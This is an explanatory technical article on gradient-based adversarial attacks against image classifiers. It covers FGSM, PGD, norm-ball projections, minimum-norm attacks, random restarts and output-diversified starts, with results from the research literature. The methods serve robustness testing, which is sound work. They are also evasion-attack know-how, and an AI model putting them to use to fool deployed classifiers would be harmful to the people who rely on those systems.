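# Combining FGSM and PGD steps in multi-step adversarial search

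## The search problem and the two basic attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although a person would still recognise it. For an image, the change may be a few brightness levels per pixel. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes making such inputs as an evasion attack, which targets a model already in use rather than its training. Researchers also use these attacks to test classifiers. They search for adversarial examples around each image in a test set and report how often the search fails.

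Most of these searches build on two procedures. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes once how the model's error responds to each pixel, then moves every pixel by the full permitted amount. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputing the response before each one and returning to the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. Both need white-box access, meaning that the tester has the model's parameters and can differentiate through the model. Stronger tests rerun FGSM and PGD from new starting points or with new objectives, run them in sequence, or use them inside a larger search.

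### The constrained maximisation

A classifier maps an input x to K scores z₁, …, z_K, called logits, and predicts the class with the highest one. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials: p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j).

The tester then sets the perturbation budget ε, the largest change the test allows, and chooses a norm to measure the size of a change. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an l∞ budget lets every value move by up to ε independently. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change. Budgets in different norms are not comparable. On CIFAR images, which are small colour pictures with 3,072 values each, *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2022) allowed 0.03 in l∞ and 0.5 in l2. Moving all 3,072 values by 0.03 produces a Euclidean length of about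 1.7, which exceeds the l2 budget.

The feasible set S contains every valid input within the budget. An image, for example, is valid if its pixels all lie between 0 and 1. In *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026), S is the overlap of two boxes, one of radius ε around the original image and one that holds all valid images. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, start from an input x that the classifier correctly assigns to class y. A point x′ in S is an adversarial example for x if the classifier's highest logit at x′ belongs to a class other than y.

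A gradient method cannot work with that definition directly. Whether the model errs is a yes-or-no matter, and at almost every point a tiny move leaves the answer unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Attacks therefore optimise a surrogate loss, a differentiable quantity that tends to rise as the model gets closer to a mistake. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the true class:

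L(x, y) = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_j e^(z_j)

The search problem is then to maximise L(x′, y) over all x′ in S.

The surrogate loss does not always match the real goal of misclassification, because it can be higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one. Suppose there are three classes and the first is the true one. Probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 give a correct answer with a cross-entropy loss of 0.92, while 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05 give a wrong answer with a loss of only 0.80. Other losses fix this particular mismatch, but both basic attacks were developed with cross-entropy.

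### One step: FGSM

Close to x, a smooth loss is almost linear. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at x, and δ for the change to the input. Then

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

and the task shrinks to making that sum as large as possible. Under an l∞ limit each δ_i can take any value from −ε to ε regardless of the others, so one can maximise the terms one at a time. The product g_iδ_i is largest when δ_i has the full size ε and the same sign as g_i. The best move is

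δ = ε · sign(g)

and the linear model predicts a gain of ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|), which is ε times the l1 norm of the gradient. This is FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived in just this way. It costs one gradient computation.

Under an l2 limit, changing one pixel more reduces how much the others can change. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum is at most ε‖g‖₂, and it reaches that value when δ points along the gradient: δ = ε · g/‖g‖₂.

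Suppose the input has three coordinates, the gradient is (3, −1, 0.2) and ε = 0.1. The l∞ move is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), with a predicted gain of 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.02 = 0.42. The gradient's Euclidean length is about 3.17, so the best l2 move of length 0.1 is roughly (0.095, −0.032, 0.006), with a predicted gain of about 0.32. The l∞ move gains more only because it is longer, with a Euclidean length of about 0.17. It also moves the third coordinate, which barely matters, as far as the first.

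The sign step moves every pixel by ε, however small its gradient, and this works well on images because they have many pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that if a linear score has n weights of average magnitude m, the step shifts the score by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though no input changes by more than ε. They argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen, and their first results were consistent with this. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, a shallow softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered test images. With ε = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, a convolutional network misclassified 87.15%. These budgets are large by later standards, and the models had not been trained to resist attacks.

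FGSM is exact when the score is linear. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on a logistic regression model that distinguishes 3s from 7s. The model's loss depends on the image only through one weighted sum of pixels, and it always rises as that sum moves towards the wrong class. The gradient therefore has the same signs at every point, so recomputing it would not change the direction of the attack. One step with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

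A deep network's loss is curved, so the linear prediction is inexact. Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018), in *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss*, showed that both the sign move and its l2 counterpart fall short of the best possible loss by a term of order ε², so they are close to optimal when ε is small, but not necessarily when it is large. For example, suppose the loss changes by 2δ − 25δ² when a single coordinate moves by δ, with ε = 0.1. The slope at the start is 2, so FGSM moves the full 0.1, for a predicted gain of 0.2. The loss instead falls by 0.05, because the move overshoots the maximum at δ = 0.04. Two steps of 0.02, with the slope recomputed before each, reach that maximum and raise the loss by 0.04.

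The linear model also makes wrong predictions on real networks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found adversarial perturbations that had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image, so the linear model would have predicted that they lower the loss. Larger successful perturbations also aligned less closely with the initial gradient.

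### Many steps: from the basic iterative method to PGD

The remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied FGSM repeatedly with a small step size, clipping every pixel after each step to keep the image within ε of the original. They called this the basic iterative method. On pixel values from 0 to 255, they moved each pixel by 1 per step and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. For ε = 16, that gives 20 steps, four more than a pixel needs to reach the limit.

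They compared the two methods on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, using the Inception v3 network. FGSM cut accuracy by about half even at the smallest values of ε, then reduced it little further until ε reached 32. The iterative method produced better adversarial images for every ε below 48. Beyond that it stopped improving, while FGSM kept lowering accuracy by adding so much noise that people could not recognise the images either.

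Mądry and colleagues put both methods into the language of constrained optimisation. The feasible set could now be any set of allowed changes, and clipping became a case of projection, the general operation of moving a point outside the set to the nearest point inside. They also started each run from a random point near the original. Line by line, PGD works like this:

1. Choose a starting point x⁰ in S, either the original input or a random feasible point.
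2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point: gᵗ = ∇L(xᵗ, y).
3. Move uphill by the step size α. Under an l∞ limit, u = xᵗ + α · sign(gᵗ). Under an l2 limit, u = xᵗ + α · gᵗ/‖gᵗ‖₂.
4. Project: xᵗ⁺¹ is the point of S nearest to u.
5. Repeat lines 2 to 4 for a set number of steps, and count a success if the model misclassifies a point along the way.

PGD is the same as FGSM when it takes a single step with α = ε from the original input. The word "descent" in its name comes from optimisation textbooks, which minimise by convention. The attack descends on the negative of the loss, which is equivalent to gradient ascent on the loss.

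Textbook PGD also differs in line 3, where it moves along the raw gradient instead of its sign. Tao, Bao and colleagues showed in *Adapting Step-size* (2023) that the sign step is equivalent to a gradient step in which each coordinate has its own step size, inversely proportional to the size of its gradient entry. For example, dividing 3, −1 and 0.2 by their magnitudes gives 1, −1 and 1. Because of these varying step sizes, the standard convergence guarantees no longer apply automatically. Tao and colleagues considered the sign step's convergence an open question even for convex objectives, so PGD's standing as an attack rests more on experience than on theory.

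Mądry and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network that they had hardened by adversarial training, which uses new adversarial examples generated as the model learns. With ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale, the network correctly classified 87.3% of clean images, 56.1% after FGSM, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the network's accuracy under attack by at least ten percentage points.

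Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained only against FGSM at large budgets learn to handle the narrow family of images that FGSM produces but show no robustness to PGD. At small budgets, the loss is often close enough to linear that the two attacks find much the same examples.

### Steps, runs, restarts and the outer search

Each step computes one gradient, makes one move and, where needed, applies a projection. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the model, so a 40-step run uses 80 queries if each pass counts as a query. Some papers count only gradient evaluations, which gives 40 for the same run, so a stated budget should specify what it counts.

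A run is a sequence of steps from one starting point. A restart is another run on the same input from a new starting point. The tester keeps the best result for each input, so an image counts as robust only if every run on it fails. If two runs each succeed on 10 of 100 images, together they succeed on between 10 and 20, depending on how many of those images are the same.

In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) measured the robustness of small networks by running 20-step PGD with three restarts and keeping the worst case for each image. To study how the loss develops during an attack on the same networks, Durgule recorded only one run per image, because picking the most damaging of several would have mixed the shape of a typical path with the effect of the selection.

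The MNIST results of Mądry and colleagues for an adversarially trained network at ε = 0.3 illustrate the effect of more steps and more runs.

| Attack | Steps per run | Runs per image | Gradient computations per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
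| PGD | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

Longer runs and additional runs both help here. The figures do not show which helps more for the same compute, because twenty runs of 40 steps take eight times as many steps in total as one run of 100.

The outer search is the procedure that chooses which runs to make, where each one starts, which objective it uses, and the order of the runs. The simplest outer search is plain restarting, which repeats the same attack with the same settings and changes only the starting point. More elaborate searches switch the loss between runs, start one attack from the end point of the previous one, or choose where to continue based on earlier results.

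### Why a failed search proves little

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Inputs that it misclassifies without any attack also count as errors. The measured figure is an upper bound on the share of inputs with no adversarial example anywhere in the feasible set, because every successful attack finds a real adversarial example, but a failed one may have missed an example that exists. Further searching can therefore lower the measured robust accuracy but never raise it.

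A weak attack can greatly overstate a model's robust accuracy. On one adversarially trained ImageNet model, Tran and colleagues measured 62.72% robust accuracy under 20-step l∞ PGD and 46.96% under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's set of several attacks. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. Most of the original evaluations relied on PGD or weaker versions of it.

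A run can stop at a local maximum of the loss while a higher one lies elsewhere in the feasible set. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered. They took this as evidence that first-order methods rarely miss a much higher loss, but acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima might exist. A search may also fail because of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples exist.

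A lower bound on robustness requires a proof. NIST names formal verification and randomised smoothing, which evaluates a model's predictions under added noise, as ways to obtain one. It notes that formal verification takes a lot of computation and that randomised smoothing reduces accuracy. Without a proof, the result depends on the search, so *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) requires tests of text classifiers to report a failed attack together with the procedure that produced it. The report should also include the budget, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes curves that show robust accuracy across a range of ε instead of at a single point. Even a full curve is an average over the test set. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that 90% robust accuracy at a given ε does not describe the inputs that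 are easiest to attack, some of which may fail at a small fraction of that budget.

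## Keeping the search inside the allowed set

After each PGD step, the projection replaces the proposed point u with the nearest point of the feasible set S in Euclidean distance, whichever norm the budget uses. The budget's norm determines the shape of S, and therefore how much computation the projection takes.

### Projections for the three common norms

Leave the valid pixel range aside for the moment and let x be the original image. Under l∞, the projection clips each change to the interval from −ε to ε:

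z_i = x_i + min(ε, max(−ε, u_i − x_i))

Under l2, if the length of the whole change exceeds ε, the projection shrinks all the changes in proportion:

z = x + (u − x) · min(1, ε/‖u − x‖₂)

An l1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes. The projection subtracts the same amount λ from the size of every change, and changes smaller than λ become zero:

z_i = x_i + sign(u_i − x_i) · max(|u_i − x_i| − λ, 0)

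If u is within the budget, λ is zero. Otherwise λ is the value at which the remaining sizes add up to ε. To find it, we sort the sizes from largest to smallest as a₁, a₂, and so on. If k changes remain nonzero, λ equals (a₁ + … + a_k − ε)/k, and k is the largest number for which a_k exceeds that λ. Sorting is the slowest step, taking on the order of d log d operations for d pixel values.

If the proposed changes are 0.6 and 0.3 and ε = 0.5, the l∞ projection gives 0.5 and 0.3, and the l2 projection gives 0.447 and 0.224. The l1 projection subtracts λ = 0.2 from each change, giving 0.4 and 0.1.

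### Adding the valid pixel range

An image's pixels must also stay between 0 and 1. Projecting onto the norm ball and then clipping to the pixel range is a shortcut that does not always give the nearest point of S. Suppose x = (0.9, 0.5), the radius is 0.5 and the proposed point is (1.5, 0.8), so the changes are again 0.6 and 0.3.

| Norm | After projecting onto the ball | After then clipping to the pixel range | Exact projection onto S |
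|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | (1.4, 0.8) | (1.0, 0.8) | (1.0, 0.8) |
| l2 | (1.347, 0.724) | (1.0, 0.724) | (1.0, 0.8) |
| l1 | (1.3, 0.6) | (1.0, 0.6) | (1.0, 0.8) |

Under l2, rescaling counts the full change of 0.6 in the first pixel against the budget, so it also shrinks the change in the second pixel. Clipping then cuts the first change to 0.1 but does not restore the second. The final change has length 0.245, whereas exact projection gives 0.316.

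The l∞ norm does not have this problem because it limits each pixel separately. The feasible set is the overlap of two boxes, which is also a box, and pixel i can range from max(0, x_i − ε) to min(1, x_i + ε). The nearest point in this box has each pixel at its nearest allowed value, so clipping to the two original boxes in either order finds it.

Clipping and then rescaling gives the correct l2 projection in the example, but not in general. With a radius of 0.3, it gives (0.995, 0.785), whereas the exact projection is (1.0, 0.783). The exact method sets the size of each change to the smaller of |u_i − x_i|/(1 + λ) and m_i, where m_i is the distance from x_i to the end of the pixel range in the direction of the change. A simple numerical search finds the λ that reduces the l2 length of the whole change to ε.

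Both shortcuts end inside S, because clipping can only bring a pixel closer to its original value, and rescaling a valid image towards another valid image keeps it valid. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes clip-then-rescale as a way to find a feasible point under l2. These inexact projections therefore never produce a false adversarial example, but they can weaken the attack.

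### The l1 case

The pixel range matters most under l1, where budgets are much larger. On CIFAR-10, ε is usually 12 for l1, compared with 0.5 for l2 and 8/255 for l∞. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) showed that two earlier l1 versions of PGD used the project-then-clip shortcut. It also proved that this shortcut never gives a point farther from x, in l1 distance, than the exact projection does. Under fairly weak conditions the shortcut's point is strictly closer, so the attack cannot reach part of S.

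The exact projection needs only one change to the l1 formula, a cap on each change at the available room:

z_i = x_i + sign(u_i − x_i) · max(0, min(|u_i − x_i| − λ, m_i))

Again, λ is zero if the capped changes already fit the budget, and otherwise λ takes the value that makes them add up to ε. Sorting still takes most of the computation. In a simulation with random images, the exact projection and the shortcut differed most when a step changed fewer than 50 pixel values. The exact projection then stayed on the surface of the l1 ball, while the shortcut landed deep inside it. The earlier attack SLIDE changes only 31 values per step on CIFAR-10.

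The pixel range also affects which step is best. On a linear loss, the best valid step takes the pixel values in order of gradient size, largest first, and moves each to the end of its range until the total change reaches the l1 budget ε. Without the range limit, the best step would put all of ε into the value with the largest gradient, but no value can move by ε = 12 when its whole range is 1. A random image has on average half a unit of room per value, so a budget of 12 covers about 25 values.

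Moving so few values per step would make progress slow. Croce and Hein's own attack, l1-APGD, starts by moving a fifth of all values at once, then moves fewer as the run proceeds. At regular checkpoints, it counts how many values in the best point so far differ from the original, and sets the number to move per step to two thirds of that count. If this number has barely fallen since the last checkpoint, the attack cuts its step size. Otherwise, it returns to the full step size and restarts from the best point.

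The stronger variant of l1-APGD also begins outside the budget. It spends the first 30% of its steps in a ball of radius 3ε, the next 30% at 2ε and the last 40% at ε, projecting the current point into the smaller set at each change. The reasoning is that the worst points of an l1 ball tend to lie on its edges and corners, where few values change. A search confined to the ball may need many steps to reach these points, but they lie in the interior of a larger ball.

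Croce and Hein isolated the effect of the projection by running each attack with both versions on two CIFAR-10 models. The exact projection gave a higher loss and a lower robust accuracy in almost all cases. It helped l1-APGD considerably and the earlier attacks slightly. With all its changes and 100 steps, l1-APGD gave a robust accuracy 1.4 to 11.7 percentage points lower than SLIDE did on 11 of 12 models. Most of that gap probably comes from the adaptive steps and the larger starting balls, since correcting the projection alone did little for SLIDE. On the remaining model, which is known to mask its gradients, robust accuracy was 33.3% under SLIDE and 41.4% under l1-APGD.

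Weak l1 attacks also caused problems in adversarial training. When Croce and Hein trained a network against ten-step SLIDE, it stayed robust to SLIDE, but its accuracy under l1-APGD fell to nearly zero. Training against ten-step l1-APGD avoided this collapse. They had no definitive explanation but suspected that the standard attack produces examples with too little variety in the number of changed pixels.

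### How projection shapes the path

Under l∞, sign steps and clipping together push the search to the edge of the box. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a pixel that starts at its original value and keeps the same gradient sign reaches its limit in four steps. Clipping then cancels each further outward step, so the pixel stays at the limit until its gradient changes sign. A pixel whose gradient keeps changing sign moves back and forth by α.

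The run stops at a corner of the box when every pixel is at a limit and every gradient entry points outward. The gradient there can still be large, but to first order no feasible move would raise the loss, so restarting from that corner with the same loss and step size would leave the run there.

Under l2, the projection removes the outward part of a step but keeps most of the sideways part. Suppose the ball has radius 0.5, the total change so far is (0.5, 0), and the next step adds (0.08, 0.06). Rescaling turns the new total, (0.58, 0.06), into about (0.497, 0.051). The point therefore slides along the surface of the ball, and it stops where the gradient points straight out from the original image.

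The l1 projection subtracts λ from the size of every change, which sets the small ones to zero and keeps the result sparse. The change to a pixel with a modest gradient may therefore restart from zero at each step. This is another reason l1 attacks depend so heavily on how many pixels they change at once.

### Searches that move the radius

A fixed radius suits tests of whether an image withstands a given budget. Minimum-norm attacks instead search for the smallest change that causes an error, and the distances they find across a set of images give an estimate of robust accuracy at every budget. Keeping the search inside the allowed set is harder for these attacks because the point must lie in the region that the model misclassifies, and there is no formula for projecting onto that region.

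The Carlini–Wagner attack, a well-known l2 method, gets around this by minimising a weighted sum of the size of the change and a term that rewards misclassification. It then has to search for the right weight. On MNIST, the best weight ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ across images, according to Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*. Their alternative, DDN, keeps the projection and changes the radius instead. Each step works as follows:

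1. Move a distance α along the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, scaled to unit length.
2. Multiply the radius by 1 − γ if the model misclassified the previous point, and by 1 + γ if it did not.
3. Rescale the total change to exactly the new radius, then clip to the pixel range.

The radius starts at 1 and γ is 0.05. Near the decision boundary, where the model's prediction changes, successes and failures alternate. Each pair multiplies the radius by (1 − γ)(1 + γ) = 1 − γ² = 0.9975, so the radius shrinks by 0.25% every two steps, which makes the search finer.

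Rony and colleagues compared DDN with the Carlini–Wagner attack on 1,000 ImageNet images. DDN with 100 steps succeeded on 99.6% of them with a mean change of 0.383, in about ten minutes. The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on all of them, but it took more than 35 hours and its mean change was 0.469. On MNIST, the Carlini–Wagner attack had a slightly smaller mean change, 1.396 against 1.424 for DDN with 1,000 steps.

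DDN works only for l2. It always rescales the change to the full radius, which hampers exploration under other norms, especially those that favour sparse changes. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) introduces FMN, an attack that projects a point only if it lies outside the current ball. FMN covers l1, l2, l∞ and l0, which counts the changed values. The l0 projection keeps only the largest changes. FMN clips to the pixel range after each projection, so it uses the inexact shortcut for l1 and l2.

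FMN also estimates its first radius from the model. Until it finds an adversarial example, it sets the radius to the size of the current change plus the predicted distance to the decision boundary. Under l∞, this distance is the true class's lead in logits over its closest rival, divided by the l1 norm of that lead's gradient. This is the FGSM prediction in reverse. For example, a lead of 0.42 with a gradient of (3, −1, 0.2) gives a distance of 0.1. *HO-FMN* (2024) later restates the algorithm with an unlimited starting radius, so that no constraint interferes with early exploration.

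After the first success, FMN multiplies the radius by 1 + γ whenever the current point fails. When the point succeeds, FMN sets the radius to either 1 − γ times its old value or the size of the smallest successful change so far, whichever is smaller. γ shrinks over the run, so the search oscillates less around the boundary.

Pintor and colleagues ran FMN on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. With settings tuned for each image and 1,000 queries, the median l1 change was 3.04, against 3.75 for the best competing attack. Under l∞, the leading attacks tied at 0.032. FMN also matched or beat PGD in all six comparisons on two standard ImageNet networks, at fixed and very small budgets. It did less well on some robust models. On one MNIST network with certified training, DDN found a median l2 change of 0.79, against 0.94 for FMN. Pintor and colleagues thought noisy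 gradients and flat regions around the clean images might explain this result.

The newer APGD-min applies a moving radius to Auto-PGD (APGD), the self-adjusting form of PGD in AutoAttack. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) start APGD-min from the same kind of boundary estimate as FMN. The radius shrinks towards the size of the best change found after each success, and expands after each failure. The step size scales with the radius. At checkpoints, the attack halves its step size and returns to the best adversarial example. For l1, it uses the exact projection onto the ball and the pixel range.

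Scionis and colleagues used an algorithm to divide 4,000 queries per image among several minimum-norm attacks. It gave APGD-min 2,900 queries under l1 and 3,200 under l∞, but only 1,600 under l2, where it gave none to DDN or FMN. These shares depend on how well each attack complements the others, so they do not isolate the value of the moving radius.

The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) does not use a radius. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, approximate the decision boundary near the current point by a flat surface and project onto the part of that surface inside the pixel range. DeepFool, an older attack, projects onto the surface and then clips, which can move the point off the surface. FAB also combines its projection of the current point with a projection of the original image, to keep the search close to the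 original. Each time it finds an adversarial example, it moves the point a tenth of the way back towards the original and continues from there.

### Leaving the allowed set for a while

Constraint relaxation repeatedly takes the search outside the budget, but every example it reports is within the budget. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*, a 2025 conference paper by Pan, Wu and colleagues, builds an l∞ attack around this idea. A run toward one target class has 150 steps in five blocks of 30. The step size α is ε/2 in the first block and halves with each new block. The radius is ε + α for the first ten steps of a block and the true budget ε for the rest, except for a single step at ε − α two thirds of the way through the block. With ε = 8/255, the radii in the first block are 12/255, 8/255 and, for one step, 4/255. After every step, the attack clips a copy of the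 point to the true budget and checks whether the model misclassifies the copy.

A pixel that goes beyond its limit returns to the same limit when the radius shrinks, but the larger radius can still help. It lets the attack compute gradients at points it would not otherwise visit, and those gradients may move other pixels in a new direction. The step at ε − α pulls pixels away from their limits, so the next gradients determine afresh where they go. This change in gradients seems a better explanation than the much larger volume of the relaxed set, which Pan and colleagues emphasise, because a single path explores almost none of that volume.

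Robust accuracy was lower under the attack than under AutoAttack for 95 of 105 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. On average, the attack used 38.3 times fewer forward passes and 15.9 times fewer backward passes. The differences in accuracy were small. For the top CIFAR-10 model, robust accuracy was 73.59% under the attack and 73.71% under AutoAttack, with 108 forward passes per image instead of 5,810.

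Pan and colleagues also ran their attack without relaxation on six models, with all other settings unchanged. Robust accuracy rose by 0.12 to 0.27 percentage points, and the attack no longer beat AutoAttack, tying with it on one model and doing slightly worse on the other five. Relaxation thus accounts for the small gain in strength. Most of the saved computation probably comes from the rest of the design, which stops at the first success and restarts only on images that came close to failing. Adding relaxation to the APGD runs inside AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy by just 0.03 and 0.05 points on two models.

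Luck alone does not explain the extra successes. On one model, the relaxed attack broke every image that AutoAttack broke, plus 18 that it missed. Pan and colleagues reran AutoAttack on those 18 images with 100 random seeds. It failed every time on ten of them and succeeded in 5% to 47% of the runs on each of the other eight.

### Constraints with no simple projection

All these methods rely on a set that a short calculation can project onto. No such calculation exists for most other lp norms or for perceptual distances, which are meant to measure how different two images look to a person. Rules that link several features of a data table can cause the same difficulty. One workaround is to penalize breaking the constraint, but Liang and colleagues point out that the final point may still violate it.

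PWCF uses PyGRANSO, a general solver for constrained optimisation. PyGRANSO handles the loss and the constraints together, requires only that they be differentiable almost everywhere, and chooses the length of each step with a line search. A separate constraint for every pixel makes the solver slow and its solutions poor, so PWCF combines them into one constraint on the total violation.

The solver stops when the total constraint violation and an estimate of how far the point is from stationary both fall below set tolerances. A point is stationary when no small feasible move would improve the objective to first order. If a run reaches the step limit without meeting both tolerances, the tester knows it is unfinished and can extend it. PGD with a fixed number of steps gives no such signal. A stationary point can still be a poor local maximum. The final point may also slightly exceed the budget,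 because Liang and colleagues set both tolerances at 0.01, so the tester has to check it against the exact budget before counting it as a success.

PWCF performed comparably to AutoAttack under l1, l2 and l∞, where fast projections already exist. It is mainly useful for distances that PGD cannot handle.

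## Choosing where each run begins

When a run has stopped at a corner of the l∞ box, more steps with the same loss will not move it, but a run from another starting point may end at a better point. PGD can start from the original image, a random point in the feasible set, or a point chosen for its effect on the model's output.

### The original image and random points

A run that starts from the original image follows the same path every time if the loss and step sizes are the same, so repeating it adds nothing. It also depends heavily on the first gradient, which is a poor guide if the model's loss curves sharply near the original image.

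A random start under l∞ usually draws each pixel's change uniformly between −ε and ε, then clips the result to the pixel range. The changes average ε/2 in size, but their effects on the output mostly cancel. On a linear score with d weights of equal size m, FGSM shifts the score by εmd, while uniform noise shifts it by zero on average, with a standard deviation of εm√(d/3). For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image, FGSM's shift is 96 times that standard deviation. Runs from different uniform starts therefore begin with nearly the same model output.

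### The arithmetic of restarts

Suppose a run from a random start succeeds on a given image with probability p. All R independent runs fail with probability (1 − p)^R, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^R

If each run independently succeeds with probability p = 0.02, the chance that at least one of R = 50 runs succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Reaching 95% takes 149 runs. Fifty failures are weak evidence that an image is safe, since all 50 runs would fail 5% of the time on an image with p = 0.058.

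The formula applies to one image at a time, and p can vary greatly between images. In each of these three test sets the average p is 0.02, so a single run breaks 2% of the images on average:

| Values of p in the test set | Expected share broken after 50 runs |
|---|---|
| 0.02 for every image | 64% |
| 0.04 for half the images, 0 for the rest | 43.5% |
| 1 for 2% of the images, 0 for the rest | 2% |

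The success probability rises more and more slowly as p grows, so using the average p in the formula overstates the result whenever p varies. A tester cannot predict from the first run's success rate how much the next 49 runs will add. Even the 18 images that AutoAttack missed in the constraint-relaxation experiments differed widely in p.

### When restarts agree and when they do not

Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times per image on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, both ordinary and adversarially trained. The runs reached similar losses at separate maxima. Their end points were about as far apart as random points in the box, and the loss dipped along the straight line between any two of them.

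Restarts can still matter when the final losses are similar, because some may fall just below the level at which the prediction changes and others just above it. For example, twenty runs fooled the adversarially trained MNIST network on a few more images than one run did.

Restarts had a much larger effect in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018), which re-tested defences that add a penalty on the logits during training. Clean logit pairing (CLP) penalises differences between the logits of two clean images, and logit squeezing (LSQ) penalises large logits. Neither trains on adversarial examples, so both require much less computation than adversarial training.

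Mosbach and colleagues attacked 1,000 MNIST test images with an l∞ budget of 0.3. They began with the usual PGD settings, 40 steps of size 0.01. After a grid search, they switched to 200 steps of size about 0.2, first with one run per image and then with 10,000 runs per image.

| Training method | 40 small steps, 1 run | 200 large steps, 1 run | 200 large steps, 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLP | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
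| LSQ | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

Better settings and more runs each removed a large part of the apparent robustness of CLP and LSQ. More runs alone lowered accuracy by 25 points for CLP and 34 for LSQ, compared with 4.7 for the adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-10 the settings mattered more, cutting the LSQ model's accuracy from 27.0% to 7.0%, and 100 runs then lowered it to 1.7%.

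The LSQ result on MNIST also shows how misleading an average p can be. One run with the larger steps left 39% of the images correctly classified, and 10,000 runs still left 5%. If every image had the same chance of surviving a run, ten runs would have left fewer than 0.01% of them.

Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final losses of all 10,000 runs for individual images on the CLP model. For some images, only a few starts led to a loss above −log 0.1, or about 2.3. Above that level, the true class has a probability below 0.1, so at least one of the other nine classes must be more probable and the attack has succeeded.

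The models differ in the shape of the loss around each image. Adversarial training repeatedly lowers the loss at the points that PGD finds, and plots of the resulting loss around test images show a fairly smooth surface. The plots for CLP and LSQ show many local maxima, where a run can stop well short of an adversarial example. The logit penalties made adversarial examples harder to find but did not remove them. The tight clusters that Mądry and colleagues found may therefore not appear with a new defence, which needs its own check.

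### Starts that change the output

Output-diversified initialisation (ODI) replaces the uniform start with a point at which the model's logits have moved in a random direction. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, proposed this procedure:

1. Draw a random point x⁰ from the feasible set S.
2. Draw a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class.
3. Multiply each logit by its class's weight, add up the results, and compute the gradient of this sum with respect to the input.
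4. Take a step of size ε along the sign of that gradient and project onto S. Under l2, use the gradient scaled to unit length instead of its sign.
5. Repeat lines 3 and 4 once with the same weights, then start the attack from the resulting point with its usual loss.
6. For the next restart, draw a new point and new weights.

With weights of 0.9, −0.7 and 0.1, for example, the two steps mainly raise the first class's logit relative to the second's. Under l∞, two steps of size ε can move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other. The gradient steps coordinate the pixel changes, so the logits move much further than under uniform noise.

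Tashiro and colleagues measured how far apart the logits of different starts were on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, using ten starts for each of 100 images. The average distance between two starts for the same image was 6.41 with ODI and 0.38 with uniform starts. Taking two ordinary PGD steps from uniform starts raised the distance only to 0.43, presumably because every run maximized the same loss and so changed the logits in much the same way.

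Tashiro and colleagues then compared attacks that used equal computation by removing two steps from each PGD run that used ODI. With 20 runs per image, ODI lowered accuracy from 46.06% to 44.45% on a CIFAR-10 network and from 43.5% to 42.3% on an ImageNet network. On MNIST, it lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. They suggested that the MNIST network is less nonlinear, so varied pixels already produce fairly varied outputs.

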